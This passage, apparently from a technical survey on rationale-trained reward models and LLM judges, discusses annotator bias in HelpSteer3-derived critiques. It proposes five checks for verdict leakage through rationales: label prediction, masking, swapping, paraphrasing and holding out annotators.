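Human annotators have habits too. All the human critiques in RM-NLHF came from HelpSteer3. Adding the process reward raised accuracy by 2.6 points on HelpSteer3's validation pairs and by an average of 1.7 points on six other tests. Much of the benefit carried over to the other tests, and the smaller gain there may reflect the habits of HelpSteer3's annotators or simply the difficulty of the tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that these critiques may not suit groups with different regional or cultural preferences.

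None of these studies separates an author's wording from the author's opinions. A direct test could have two teacher models explain the same verdicts, then have each rewrite the other's rationales without changing the points. Training a separate judge on each of the four combinations of points and wording would show whether the points or the wording changes the judge's verdicts. Including answers from both teachers in the test set would show whether a judge favors the teacher whose wording it learned.

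### Checks for leaks

Developers can test for these leaks with five fairly cheap checks. Some published studies have run similar tests, though usually for other purposes.

| Check | Sign of a leak | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the rationale alone | accuracy well above chance | Hase and colleagues, on older explanation datasets |
| Mask the words that state the verdict | the judge's accuracy drops sharply | EnGRICH removes the final choice, but its ablations don't test this step |
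| Swap in a rationale from another pair | the judge follows the borrowed verdict | RDPO and the robot study by Yang and colleagues shuffled rationales or labels in training |
| Paraphrase the rationale | verdicts change though the points don't | Yang and colleagues reworded their training labels |
| Hold out some annotators | gains shrink on the new annotators' data | Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a set with different annotators |

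The first check needs data in which A and B win equally often. Otherwise, a classifier can beat 50% by always naming the more frequent winner. Li, Wang and colleagues balanced the two positions in the part of their data without human critiques.

Masking should cover the final choice and any phrase that states a preference, such as "B is better" or "I prefer the second reply". A classifier may still predict the verdict from the masked rationale, because a reason like "A breaks the limit" implies it. That alone is no reason to discard the rationale, since the judge may still be checking it against the replies.

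Swapping rationales between pairs shows whether a judge copies the verdict implied by a rationale's wording. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time without a rationale and 95% with the correct one. If rationales from randomly chosen other pairs lower its accuracy to about 75%, it is ignoring rationales that don't fit. If they lower it to 50%, it is probably copying their verdicts. Shuffling rationales during training, as in RDPO, instead tests whether their content contributes anything to learning.

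A language model that paraphrases a rationale adds its own style. Paraphrasing with two different models helps separate the judge's reaction to new wording from a preference for one model's prose. Someone also needs to check that the rewritten text still makes the same points.

To hold out annotators, a developer has to split the data by person, because a split by prompt would leave the same people's habits in both the training and test sets. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rationale consistency rose much less on a set with different annotators than on HelpSteer3. But the set with different annotators contained only creative writing, so the subject may explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would use the same prompts and answers and change only the annotators.
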